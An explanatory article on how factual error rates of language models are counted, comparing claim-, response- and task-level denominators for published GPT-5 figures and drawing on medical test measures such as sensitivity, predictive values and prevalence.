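# Choosing units and denominators for reporting the factual error rates of AI models

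## What is being counted: errors, claims, responses and tasks

A factual error is a false statement about the world that a language model presents as true. A factual error rate is a count of these errors divided by a count of chances to make one. Developers publish such rates when they release a model, outside testers publish their own, and buyers, journalists and regulators compare them. Many papers and product announcements call these errors "hallucinations", a word that researchers also use for text that departs from a document supplied with the prompt.

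The many published error rates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, run from under 1% to 81%. Most come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document that accompanied the release, and concern gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI tested this version on long written answers, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Outsiders also tested GPT-5. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 difficult questions to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and to 35 other models. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a *Nature* news story reposted by Human Progress, gives a figure for citations to academic papers.

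| Rate | Errors | Divided by | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% to 1.0% | false claims | all claims | long answers, web access on | OpenAI |
| 1.1% to 3.7% | false claims | all claims | long answers, web access off | OpenAI |
| 4.5% | claims with a minor or major error | all claims | ChatGPT traffic, web access on | OpenAI |
| 4.8% | responses with a major error | all responses | ChatGPT traffic, web access on | OpenAI |
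| 39% | wrong citations | all citations | literature questions, web access off | Human Progress |
| 40% | wrong answers | all questions | SimpleQA, web access off | OpenAI |
| 81% | wrong answers | questions without a fully correct answer | AA-Omniscience, no tools | Jackson and colleagues |

### Four choices behind one percentage

These figures can differ without anyone misreporting, because whoever produces an error rate decides what counts as an error, what to divide the errors by, which prompts to use, and which judge to trust.

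Testers can disagree about what counts as an error even when a question has a single numerical answer. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues mark "28.0" as incorrect and "25" as partially correct, because it is accurate but not at the right level of detail. A stricter tester would count 25 as an error, and a more lenient one would accept it. OpenAI separates major from minor errors in only one of its two rates for ChatGPT traffic. Its figure of 4.5% of claims includes minor errors, while its figure of 4.8% of responses excludes them.

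The 81% figure results mostly from the choice of denominator, which excludes the 39% of AA-Omniscience questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. The rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an admission that it did not know. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, kept this definition in version 1.1, launched in October 2026.

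Prompts matter at least as much. With web access, OpenAI's claim-level error rate is around 1% on public long-answer prompts and 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic. On one of the public sets, which asks for biographies of notable people, turning web access off raises the rate from 1.0% to 3.7%. Instructions can also shift the result. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than getting the answer wrong.

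Most of these tests use another language model as the judge. OpenAI graded the long answers with o3, its own earlier model, and Jackson and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a developer changes the judge or the prompts, the metric usually keeps its name, so the change is easy to miss. This may have happened with GPT-5. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI's next round of charts gave GPT-5 Thinking error rates of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. If those numbers are right, the claim-level rate fell to a quarter of its August value while the response-level rate rose by half. The model may have changed a little in the meantime, since OpenAI compares against the latest versions of its older models, but a change in the model alone seems unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions.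 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because graders, datasets and other details change. The warning concerns safety tests, but the same reasoning applies to factual ones.

### The units, on one sample answer

Suppose that a museum curator, preparing a wall panel on the Hubble Space Telescope, asks a model for the main facts and receives this:

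> The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 aboard the shuttle Discovery. Its main mirror is 2.4 meters across. Astronauts visited it five times for repairs and upgrades, the last time in 2011.

All of this is true except the last date. The final visit took place in 2009.

The whole text is one *response*, meaning everything the model says in reply to one prompt. A *claim* is one statement in a response that a reader can check separately. One reasonable way to divide this response gives five claims: Hubble went into orbit in April 1990; it went up aboard Discovery; its main mirror is 2.4 meters across; astronauts visited it five times; the last visit was in 2011. One of the five is false, so the *claim-level error rate*, false claims divided by all claims checked, is 20%. The *response-level error rate* is the share of responses with at least one factual error. Here it is 100%,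 because the only response contains an error.

The model then receives three more prompts. It answers two of them with five true claims each and replies to the last that it does not know, which is an *abstention*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines an abstention as a reply that gives no specific answer, and Jackson and colleagues also include replies that ask for more context. Across the four prompts, 1 of 15 claims is false (6.7%) and 1 of 4 responses contains an error (25%). The abstention counts as a response but contains no claims about telescopes, so it lowers the response-level rate and does not change the claim-level rate.

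The *grader* is the person or model that decides that 2011 is wrong. Graders make mistakes too, which makes the measured error rate differ from the true one.

A *task* is the piece of work the user wants done, here the wall panel. It may take many responses and steps. The *task-level error rate* is the share of tasks whose result is wrong because of a factual error. If the curator prints "2011" on the wall, the task has failed. If the panel has room only for the launch date and the mirror, the same faulty response does no damage. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) comes close to using this unit. Coding agents rebuilt 51 published research papers from a short overview plus the original figures, tables and references, and the study counted the statements in each rebuilt paper that contradicted the original. Claude Code averaged more than 10 per paper and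 Codex around 3. These averages measure errors per task rather than the share of papers that the errors spoiled, and an author might well reject a paper with 3 errors as firmly as one with 10.

Response-level and task-level rates also need a threshold for how serious an error must be before the whole response or task counts as wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) uses the lowest possible threshold, counting any response that contains a hallucination of any kind. It tested three AI tools on queries about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses (30%). OpenAI's 4.8% counts only major errors, so the two rates would not be comparable even if the prompts had been identical.

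Claim-level rates are usually much lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims, as OpenAI explains in a footnote to *Introducing GPT-5.2*. The two rates in the GPT-5 card, 4.5% and 4.8%, are therefore surprisingly close, probably in large part because the response-level figure excludes minor errors.

Careful readers can mix up these units. *GPT-5 Is Here*, an article on the launch in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that GPT-5's error rate was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's, "11.6% vs 20.6%". All three figures come from the system card, but the 26% is the reduction in the per-claim rate (from 12.9% to 9.6%), while 11.6% and 20.6% are per-response rates. The per-response rate fell by 44%. The same sentence in the article pairs a 65% improvement for the reasoning model with a fall from 22% to 4.8%, which is a 78% reduction.

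### How a response becomes a list of claims

Responses are easy to count, but to count claims, someone first has to divide the text into pieces, and the size of those pieces affects the error rate.

The common method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked models for biographies, had a language model break each sentence into short "atomic facts", and reported the share of those facts that Wikipedia supported. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with Google searches run by a language model. SAFE also rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, and drops facts irrelevant to the question. The same paper introduced LongFact, a set of prompts asking for detailed answers about people, places or broad concepts.

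OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5 builds directly on earlier methods of counting claims and uses prompts from FActScore and LongFact. First, o3 lists the factual claims in a response. Then o3, with a web browser, checks the claims in batches of ten, running up to three searches for each claim and marking it true, false or unsure. The GPT-5 system card prints the instructions for both steps. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns. It must concern the real world, so statements inside a story or poem do not count, and its subject must match or relate to something in the prompt. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, still reports a claim-level rate, alongside a response-level one, for prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic.

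The instructions include a worked example in which a two-sentence description of Barack Obama becomes six claims. "American politician and attorney" is split into two claims, one for each profession, but "From 2009 to 2017" stays as one, although either date could be wrong on its own. Another splitter could just as reasonably have produced four claims or seven.

The effect on the rate is easiest to see in a single sentence with one false date: "Marie Curie, a Warsaw-born physicist and chemist, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904." The year should be 1903. One splitter might produce two claims:

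1. Marie Curie was a Warsaw-born physicist and chemist.
2. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904.

One of the two is false, for a rate of 50%. Another splitter might produce five:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was a physicist.
3. Marie Curie was a chemist.
4. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
5. Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics dates from 1904.

The rate is now 20%, although the sentence and its mistake are unchanged and both lists are faithful to the text. A less careful splitter could add "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1904" as a sixth claim, which would count the wrong year twice and raise the rate to 33%.

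Tools that automatically split a response into claims seem to rarely distort what it says. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026), on long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Most were minor. Five slightly changed the meaning, and three left a segment only partly split. Correcting those splits by hand and rescoring them changed the score by an average of 0.07 for the corrected segments and 0.006 across all 120.

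Those samples are small, though their results point in the same direction. But they test whether the list of claims matches the text, and both Curie lists would pass. How finely to split the text into claims is a separate decision, and both finer and coarser splits have drawbacks.

Splitting text too coarsely hides errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which a statement with several parts is left whole and the checking model approves it on evidence for only some of them. For the Curie sentence, a grader that found ample proof of the prize might also accept the wrong date, and the two-claim list would then give an error rate of 0% instead of 50%. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised the accuracy of automated fact-checking by 25.8 percentage points on dense scientific statements, which often contain two or three facts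 per sentence, and by 0.2 points on a set of claims that were already simple.

Splitting text into very small claims removes context. "The prize dates from 1904" can't be checked without knowing which prize, and adding that context makes the claim larger again. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) refers to this trade-off in concluding that neither extreme is ideal. Fine splitting also produces inessential claims that are hard to verify. *DecMetrics* (2025) counted a statement as supported only if the source document supported every part of it. Fact-checking performance dropped slightly, which the paper attributes to inessential parts of this kind.

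Splitting responses into finer claims can bias the error rate in either direction. It lowers the rate by adding true claims around each false one, and raises it by exposing errors that a coarser list would have missed. Comparing two models is safer when both go through the same splitter than when the figures come from different laboratories. Even then, the comparison may be unfair if one model writes dense sentences and the other writes padded ones.

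### Trivial and repeated claims

Padding can lower any claim-level error rate, because every claim has the same weight. Suppose the model adds five claims to the five-claim version of the Curie sentence: that Curie was a scientist, worked in a laboratory, studied radioactivity, is famous, and received an award. All five are true but tell the reader little. The error rate drops from 20% to 10%, even though the year is still wrong. OpenAI's relevance rule would not remove these additions, since Curie is the subject of every one.

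One partial safeguard is to publish the number of correct claims next to the rate, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT traffic. The average response from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims, against 7.7 for o3, whose claim-level rate was 12.7%. The newer model therefore did not get its lower rate by making more correct claims, though it could have made easier ones, which a count would not show. A more thorough remedy is to weight claims by what is at stake, as *VetScore* does, because a wrong drug dose should count for more than a wrong remark about a breed's coat. However, somebody has to set the weights, which adds another judgment to the rate.

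Repetition distorts the rate in a similar way. If a longer answer gives the wrong year three times and the other four facts correctly once each, a grader who counts every mention finds 3 errors in 7 claims, or 43%, while one who counts distinct claims finds 1 in 5, or 20%. OpenAI's instructions are to list a repeated claim only once. That seems right for measuring what a model gets wrong, though it doesn't account for readers being more likely to remember a wrong year they see three times.

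### Unsupported claims and false claims

A grader may find evidence that supports a claim, evidence that contradicts it, or no evidence either way. In the last case, the claim is unsupported but may still be true. Miyai and colleagues sort the statements in a rebuilt paper into supported, neutral and contradictory, and note that absence from the original does not imply contradiction. They count only contradictions as hallucinations, after a second check to remove false alarms, and their headline figure includes only major ones.

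FActScore measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, so a true detail of somebody's life counted against the model if Wikipedia did not include it. OpenAI's graders can label ambiguous or inconclusive cases "unsure", but the card does not explain how those claims are counted in the final rate. Suppose a grader marks 90 of 100 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure. The error rate is 4% if the unsure claims count as non-errors, 4.3% if they are left out of the denominator, and 10% if they count as errors.

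Definitions can change even within one paper. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes hallucination in its introduction as content that is incorrect, unsupported, unverifiable, inconsistent with its context or misleading. The formula used for its results counts a claim only if it is both unsupported and incorrect, which is a much narrower definition. A reader who applies the first definition to the reported rate will think that the rate covers more than it does.

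An error count also depends on what the output is checked against. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's training data or with the material in its prompt, and "factuality" for whether a statement is correct according to outside sources. A statement can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A model whose training data ended before the most recent Summer Olympics may faithfully repeat what it learned and still name the wrong games as the latest, while a summary can add a true fact that the source text never mentioned. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives GPT-5 a "grounded" hallucination rate of 1.4%, from the company Vectara, which tests whether a model stays faithful to a text it has to summarize. OpenAI also reports 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking, for claims about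 people, places and other specific objects without web access. The two figures match by coincidence, since Vectara compared the output with a supplied document and OpenAI compared it with facts about the world.

Whether a report counts unsupported claims or only false ones can change which model has the lower error rate. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) used questions written by experts to test systems that look up legal documents before they answer. It gives an overall rate and a strict rate that counts only direct contradictions of the available evidence, each measured per claim and per answer. Systems built on GPT-4 often had slightly lower overall rates, but those built on GPT-5 had consistently lower strict rates. On these results, a law firm worried about plain misstatements of the law would choose GPT-5, while a firm that wants every sentence traceable to a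 document might have reason to keep GPT-4.

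## How medicine reports test accuracy, and why prevalence matters

Long before anyone measured language models, doctors had more than one sensible way to turn the wrong results of a scan or blood test into a rate. In 1947 Jacob Yerushalmy, who was studying how much radiologists differ in reading X-rays, introduced two such rates, sensitivity and specificity. Doctors now also use predictive values and likelihood ratios. All of these describe a test fairly, but for the same test one can be 90% and another 9%.

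### The two-by-two table

All of these measures come from one small table. Its columns give the patients' true condition, which doctors establish by a more reliable method such as surgery or a biopsy. Its rows give the test result. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, use a study in which 344 patients had a liver scan:

| | Abnormal liver | Normal liver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan (positive) | 231 true positives | 32 false positives | 263 |
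| Normal scan (negative) | 27 false negatives | 54 true negatives | 81 |
| Total | 258 | 86 | 344 |

"Positive" here means only that the test flags the condition, which is usually bad news for the patient.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition who test positive. Of the 258 patients with an abnormal liver, 231 had an abnormal scan, so the sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition who test negative, here 54 of 86, or 63%. Each is calculated from one column, which contains only patients with the same true state.

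A doctor with a scan result needs to reason in the other direction, from the result to the patient's true state. Predictive values serve this purpose, and each is calculated from one row of the table. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. In their next note, Altman and Bland calculate it as 231 of 263, or 88%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared cases that do not have the condition, which is 54 of 81, or 67%. (The note gives 0.59, an arithmetic error.)

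Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse when stated in words. In the liver study, 90% of patients with abnormal livers had abnormal scans, which is the sensitivity, and 88% of patients with abnormal scans had abnormal livers, which is the positive predictive value. The two figures happen to be close, so they are easy to mistake for one fact. Doctors make this mistake too, in experiments and presumably in clinics.

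Feinstein (1975), in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, called going from diagnosis to test result "backward". Researchers who evaluate a new test usually start with people whose diagnosis they have already confirmed. Doctors who later use the test don't yet know the diagnosis, so the useful denominator for them is the number of positive results or the number of negative ones.

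The term "false positive rate" does not specify its denominator. Feinstein used it to mean false positives divided by all positive results, which for the liver scan is 32 of 263, or 12%. Statisticians today usually use it to mean false positives divided by all people without the condition, which is 32 of 86, or 37%.

### Bayes' rule and prevalence

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of all cases that have the condition. In the liver study it was 258 of 344, or 75%, far higher than a family doctor would see. Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence.

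Two groups of people test positive. The first group has the condition and the test catches it. As a share of everyone tested, this group is sensitivity × prevalence. The second group does not have the condition and the test flags them anyway. Their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The positive predictive value is the first group divided by both groups together:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

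This is Bayes' rule applied to a medical test. The general rule is P(condition | positive) = P(positive | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(positive), where P means "probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". It converts the probability of a positive result given the condition into the probability of the condition given a positive result. By the same reasoning, the negative predictive value is specificity × (1 − prevalence) divided by the probability of a negative result.

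The formula is easier to follow with counts of people. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%. If the prevalence is 1%, 100 of them have the condition, and the test flags 90 of those. It also flags 9% of the 9,900 people without the condition, which is 891 people. Of the 981 people who test positive, only 90 have the condition. The table repeats the calculation at two higher prevalences.

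| Prevalence | People with the condition | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 891 | 90 of 981 (9%) | 9,009 of 9,019 (99.9%) |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 900 of 1,710 (53%) | 8,190 of 8,290 (98.8%) |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 4,500 of 4,950 (91%) | 4,550 of 5,050 (90.1%) |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. At low prevalence, most of its positive results are wrong because healthy people far outnumber those with the condition. The test wrongly flags 9% of 9,900 healthy people, or 891, and correctly flags 90% of the 100 people with the condition, or 90. But a negative result becomes more trustworthy as the condition becomes rarer.

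The liver scan's predictive values also change with prevalence. Altman and Bland calculate that with a prevalence of 25% instead of 75%, its positive predictive value would drop from 88% to 45%, while its negative predictive value would rise to 95%. Screening the general public is a more extreme case. Feinstein imagined a new cancer test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, used where 150 people in every 100,000 have cancer. Fewer than 1% of its positive results would be correct.

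High prevalence can make a useless test look good. Feinstein considered a test no better than a coin toss, with sensitivity and specificity both at 50%, applied to 100 people with a disease and 10 without. It gives 50 true positives and 5 false positives, for a positive predictive value of 91%. But 91% of the group already had the disease, so the test added no information. Readers therefore need to compare a predictive value with the prevalence to judge how much a test adds.

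Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, doesn't solve the problem. Eisenberg, in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, notes that it also depends on prevalence and always lies between sensitivity and specificity. For the test in the table, accuracy at 1% prevalence is 91%. Telling everyone they are healthy, without testing them, would be correct 99% of the time but would miss every sick person.

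### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a test result adds to what a doctor already suspected. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines it as the probability of a particular result in people with the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in people without it. For a positive result, that is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). The test in the table has a positive likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.09 = 10, so a positive result is ten times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which here is 0.10 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.11.

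To use the ratio, a doctor first turns the probability of disease before the test into odds, meaning the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. A prevalence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Then:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 10, odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is 10 chances in 109, or 9%. Odds of 1 to 9 (a prevalence of 10%) become 10 to 9, or 53%, and even odds become 10 to 1, or 91%. These match the figures in the table but take much less arithmetic. The shortcut works because Bayes' rule calculates both the chance of disease and the chance of no disease by dividing by the overall probability of a positive result, which cancels in the ratio of the two.

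Deeks and Altman cite a rule of thumb that a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 is usually strong evidence for or against a diagnosis. The test in the table is right at the upper threshold, but at a prevalence of 1% its positive results are still wrong ten times out of eleven, because even strong evidence can leave a very unlikely diagnosis fairly unlikely.

Likelihood ratios also work for tests with more than two possible results. Deeks and Altman use smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease, measuring it in pack-years (packs smoked per day times years of smoking). Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked at least 40 pack-years, compared with 2 of 144 patients without it. The ratio is about 20, which raises a 10% probability of disease to 69%. A history of 20 to 40 pack-years has a ratio of 1.01 and is no evidence either way. Classifying every history as "positive"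 or "negative" would lose that information. These ratios can be imprecise, however. Because only two patients without the disease had smoked so heavily, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 20 runs from 5 to 83, so the 10% probability could rise to anything between 36% and 90%.

### The spectrum effect

Sensitivity and specificity can vary from one clinic to the next, although they are treated as fixed above, with only the prevalence updated. Adding healthy people to a study doesn't change a test's sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have the condition. But hospital patients tend to be sicker than family practice patients, and many tests find advanced disease more easily than early disease, so the same test can have a higher sensitivity in a hospital. Researchers call this variation the *spectrum effect* or *spectrum bias*.

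Feinstein described how badly the choice of study subjects can mislead. Researchers evaluate a new cancer test on hospital patients with cancer and on healthy hospital staff. The test responds to malnutrition, but the researchers don't know this. Most of the patients are malnourished and the staff are not, so sensitivity and specificity both look excellent. Once doctors start using the test, it misses well-nourished people with early cancer and flags malnourished people who have had a stroke.

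Three years later Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many real tests that had first looked promising proved worthless. They identified two main faults. Some studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. In others, the test interpretation and the final diagnosis were not independent, which can make them agree more often than they should.

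An early study of the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein linked to some tumors, found high hopes for the test: CEA was present in 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97%. Later experience was less encouraging. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the test's sensitivity is low for early colon cancer and rises with the stage of the disease, so it works worst for catching cancer early. CEA levels are also more often high in smokers and in people with inflammatory conditions.

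Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why such shifts are normal even for a well-designed test. Many diseases are a matter of degree, with a cut-off that separates sick from healthy. For diabetes, one cut-off is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Because every measurement is slightly off, someone whose true level is 7.1 could test on either side of the cut-off, while someone at 12 will almost certainly test above it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick people are close to the cut-off, and specificity on how many of the healthy people are.

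In a simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues kept the test's cut-off fixed and shifted the whole population up or down relative to it. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell because the remaining cases were milder, and specificity rose because fewer healthy people were near the cut-off. Sensitivity and specificity both varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. A second simulation split the population into two more clearly separated groups. At 20% prevalence, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in the first simulation but 98% and 99% in the second, so prevalence alone is not enough to predict how a test will perform.

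In real studies, sensitivity and specificity do shift with prevalence, though unevenly. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review that reanalyzed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Each meta-analysis pooled at least 10 studies of one diagnostic test. The reviewers excluded studies whose researchers had fixed the numbers of sick and healthy participants in advance, since prevalence is artificial there. They modeled how sensitivity and specificity changed with prevalence within each meta-analysis. Between the lowest and highest prevalence, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The association was statistically significant in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to fall by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

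One of the largest shifts involved spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Prevalence ranged from 25% to 82% across the studies in that meta-analysis. Over that range, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%, specificity fell from 97% to 58%, and the positive likelihood ratio fell from about 25 to 2.4. If a doctor's patients have a 30% chance of a clot, the likelihood ratio for that prevalence is 18, and a positive scan raises the chance to 89%. If the doctor instead uses the ratio of 6.2 from a study with a prevalence of 57%, the calculated chance is only 73%.

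A much larger analysis, covering 6,909 studies, found that both measures varied with prevalence. The odds that a test would catch a sick person were 47% higher in the highest quarter of prevalence than in the lowest, and the odds that it would clear a healthy person were 53% lower. Both differences are in the direction that the first simulation predicts. Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself causes the change. More likely, something else affects both prevalence and accuracy, such as how ill the patients are or how they were referred. Errors in the "true" diagnosis can produce a similar pattern.

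*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for all practical purposes, and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. This is poor advice for anyone about to use a hospital's figures in a family practice, but it is defensible for a first lesson. Of the 23 meta-analyses, 15 showed no significant association, although some included so few studies that a real one would have been easy to miss.

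### Carrying figures from one clinic to another

A hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows how a test can perform much worse in a doctor's office than in a published study. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. The first published report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In that sample, about 96% of positive results would be correct. Because infection is less common among the doctor's own patients, the doctor recalculates with a prevalence of 10% and gets 78%.

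Even 78% is too high, because the doctor corrected for prevalence but used a sensitivity and specificity measured in patients whose infections were more obvious than those in the general population. A second report evaluates the same test in the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those figures, a positive result is right only 50% of the time.

Predictive values from a study do not apply in a clinic with a different prevalence, so a doctor has to recalculate them. Deeks and Altman presented likelihood ratios as the way to do this. The arithmetic is sound, but the ratios can change too, as they did for the CT scans, so the method works well only if the patients in the study resemble those in the clinic. A very different prevalence suggests that they may not. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test in the population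 it will be used on.

*Spectrum bias* (2008) says researchers should evaluate a test in all the relevant groups of patients or, where they can't, state explicitly which patients they included. STARD, the reporting standard for studies of test accuracy, recommends reporting similar details. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002) adds that a varied group of patients is an advantage because it lets researchers see how performance changes from one setting to another. A single average over the whole group would hide those changes.

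*Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a review of early-detection tests, names spectrum bias as the central reason promising results shrink in practice. Early studies of these tests still compare patients whose cancer is often advanced with healthy volunteers, much as in Feinstein's example from 1975.

*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity refers to "the individuals who have the disease" without naming the population they belong to. The statement "the sensitivity of this test is 90%" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "this model's error rate is 5%".

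### Stating the condition and the test

Anyone applying these measures to a language model has to define the condition and the test. Small changes to either definition can change the figures a lot, even with the same data. Feinstein showed this with a study of whether nurses could detect a child's fever by touch, in which a thermometer gave the true temperature in 1,149 cases. When the condition was any fever (38°C or more), touch had a sensitivity of 58%. When the condition was a major fever (39°C or more) and only a nurse's judgment of major fever counted as positive, sensitivity was 41%. Excluding every case in which either the nurse or the thermometer indicated a minor fever raised it to 83%, but those intermediate cases are the hardest to judge.

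Most published error rates for language models are not among the four percentages in the two-by-two table. For example, OpenAI found that 4.8% of GPT-5's responses to ChatGPT prompts contained a major error. If the condition is "contains a major error", this figure estimates its prevalence among responses. Sensitivity and predictive values apply only when there is also a test meant to distinguish responses with the condition from those without it, and there are two useful candidates for language models.

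The first is the model's own decision to answer, which works as a test of whether it knows the answer. The condition is "the model knows", and the result is positive if the model answers and negative if it abstains. A wrong answer is a false positive, and an abstention on a question that the model could have answered correctly is a false negative. The positive predictive value is the share of the model's answers that are right, so the *error rate among answers* is 100% minus that value. Sensitivity is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model knows the answer to. It is harder to measure, because a tester has to find out what the model would have said when it abstained, for example by asking again and requiring an answer.

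The second is the grader, which works as a test for errors. The condition is "this claim is false" or "this response contains an error", and the result is positive when the grader marks it wrong. A false positive is a correct claim that the grader rejects, and a false negative is an error that it misses. To measure either, a tester needs a more reliable judgment of the same claims, made without knowing the grader's verdict. A positive result here is bad news because it means that the grader found a mistake, unlike in the first pairing, where it is good news because it means that the model gave an answer.

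## Questions asked, questions answered, questions missed: three denominators for wrong answers

Short factual questions are the easiest place to treat a model's decision to answer as a test of whether it knows the answer. Each response contains at most one answer, so nobody has to split it into claims, and a grader needs only four labels. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Testers divide the wrong answers, *i*, by one of three totals:

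| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among questions | i ÷ (c + i + p + a) | share of all questions that got a wrong answer |
| Error rate among answers | i ÷ (c + i) | share of the model's answers that were wrong |
| Error rate among misses | i ÷ (i + p + a) | share of missed questions that got a wrong answer |

A "miss" is any question the model did not answer fully correctly, including one on which it abstained. The error rate among answers excludes partial answers, and counting them as answers would lower it slightly.

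### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. One asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so *p* is zero.

In 2025 OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of the GPT-5 reasoning model, with the older o4-mini:

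| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate among questions | 26 of 100 (26%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Error rate among answers | 26 of 48 (54%) | 75 of 99 (76%) |
| Error rate among misses | 26 of 78 (33%) | 75 of 76 (99%) |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly the same number of questions right. On the rest, o4-mini almost always guessed, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about two-thirds of the time.

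The size of the improvement depends on the denominator. The newer model gives about a third as many wrong answers per question asked, which is the rate that OpenAI equates with hallucination. The improvement is much smaller for someone who has just received an answer. The chance that the answer is wrong has dropped from 76% to 54%, so it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

A model can also bring each of these rates down to zero by abstaining. If it never answers, its error rates among questions and among misses are both zero. If it answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 4,325, its error rate among answers is also zero. So none of the three rates means much without the share of questions the model got right.

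### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as the share of missed questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's hallucination rate was 75% under OpenAI's definition, which uses all questions as the denominator, and 99% under AA-Omniscience's.

In medical terms, an answer is a positive result in a test for whether the model knows. If the model did not know the answer to any question it missed, the misses are all the cases without the condition, and the wrong answers are the false positives. The share of misses that are wrong answers is then one minus the specificity. A user reading an answer needs the error rate among answers, which is one minus the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule converts one rate to the other, with the model's accuracy as the prevalence.

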